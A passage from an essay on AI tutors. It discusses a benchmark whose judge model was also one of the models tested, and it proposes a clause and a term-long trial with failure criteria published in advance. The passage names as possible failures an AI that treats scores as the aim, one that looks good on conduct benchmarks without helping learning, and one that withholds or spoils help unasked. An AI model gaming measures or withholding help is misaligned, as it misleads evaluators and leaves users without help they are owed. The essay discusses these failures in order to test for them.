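Every conversation has the same weight, so an idea with more criteria has more influence on the total. A benchmark on risks to children and a Stanford list of harms supply about a third of the criteria. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also publish results that weight the 26 benchmarks equally, and advise readers to look at individual criteria before the totals.

The judging seems reasonably reliable, though the evidence comes from small samples. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, agreed with the majority of outside experts 83.3% of the time on conversations that several of them had marked. The experts agreed with one another least about whether an AI had supported learning, the criterion that matters most here. GPT-5.6 Luna was also one of the ten models tested, and it came second, behind another OpenAI model. This may be a coincidence, but a judge that wasn't being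 tested would have been better.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that an AI's good behaviour on their criteria doesn't show that users become better learners. Northcutt and colleagues measured both conduct and learning, and found a hint that the two can diverge. Anthropic's models most often showed the teaching behaviours the researchers looked for, such as giving the student a chance to try first. But among the strongest mathematics students, four of the five largest average gains came with Google's models.

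### A test plan for the clause

Before anyone tests the clause, it needs a seventh sentence:

An AI should treat test scores, ratings and other measures as evidence of whether it is helping, never as the aim, and should let people who did not build it check the results.

However, developers usually have to train an AI on some kind of score. A company could train on some measures and reserve others for testing, but then it couldn't use some of its best data to improve the tutor. It would probably also have to replace the hidden tests regularly as developers learned what was in them.

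The trial could run for a school term with adults who already want an assistant. Each participant would first write down what they hoped to get from it, such as learning fractions or just getting things done. Researchers would then randomly give a third of them an assistant with the clause, a third the same model with ordinary instructions, and a third a textbook with the same suggested study time. Comparing the two assistants would show what difference the clause makes, and comparing them with the textbook would show whether both do harm. The researchers should follow up everyone they assigned, including those who drop out, to avoid repeating the problem in the first fractions experiment.

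Everyone would take a test without AI at the start, at the end of term and three months later. The later tests should include unfamiliar kinds of problem, and the researchers should pay for correct answers to give people a reason to try. If scores varied as much as they did in Liu and colleagues' replication, each group would need about 500 people for an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference. But most users may not want to learn anything, and the assistant hasn't failed if someone who uses it for football results learns no history. If only one in six users wanted to learn, and only they improved, a six-point gain for them would be a one-point gain overall, and each group would need about 18,000 people. So the main comparison should cover only people who said beforehand that they wanted to learn.

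The researchers also need to find out whether people endorse the change. They could show Ben his test scores, the hours he spent and how often the tutor offered him lessons, then ask whether he would choose the same tutor again and whether it served the goals he wrote down. A person should ask these questions, because the tutor might influence his answers, and should ask them again three months later, after Ben has spent some time without the tutor. The researchers have to consider his answers and scores together, because people often like help that weakens their judgement and can learn a great deal from a tutor they resent.

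Ruth needs a different test. Observers who don't know which version of the assistant she has could record how often she reaches for the music button and how often she seems distressed. If she relies on a device to communicate, taking it away to measure her unaided ability would be cruel and uninformative.

The company should publish, before the trial starts, the results that would count as failure:

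- People who wanted to learn do worse after three months than those with the ordinary assistant or the textbook.
- Beginners fall behind while advanced students improve, even if the average rises.
- Scores rise, but many people leave early or say they wouldn't choose the assistant again.
- The assistant does well on benchmarks of conduct while the delayed scores stay the same.
- Transcripts show it withholding or spoiling help when nobody had asked it to.
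- People who began with different goals end up in the same few pursuits.

Researchers can't learn much in one term about that last sign, or about whether anyone's life is going better. They could ask the same people about their work, friends and interests after two years and again after five. But by then most of them, including many who started with the textbook, will have used several other assistants.
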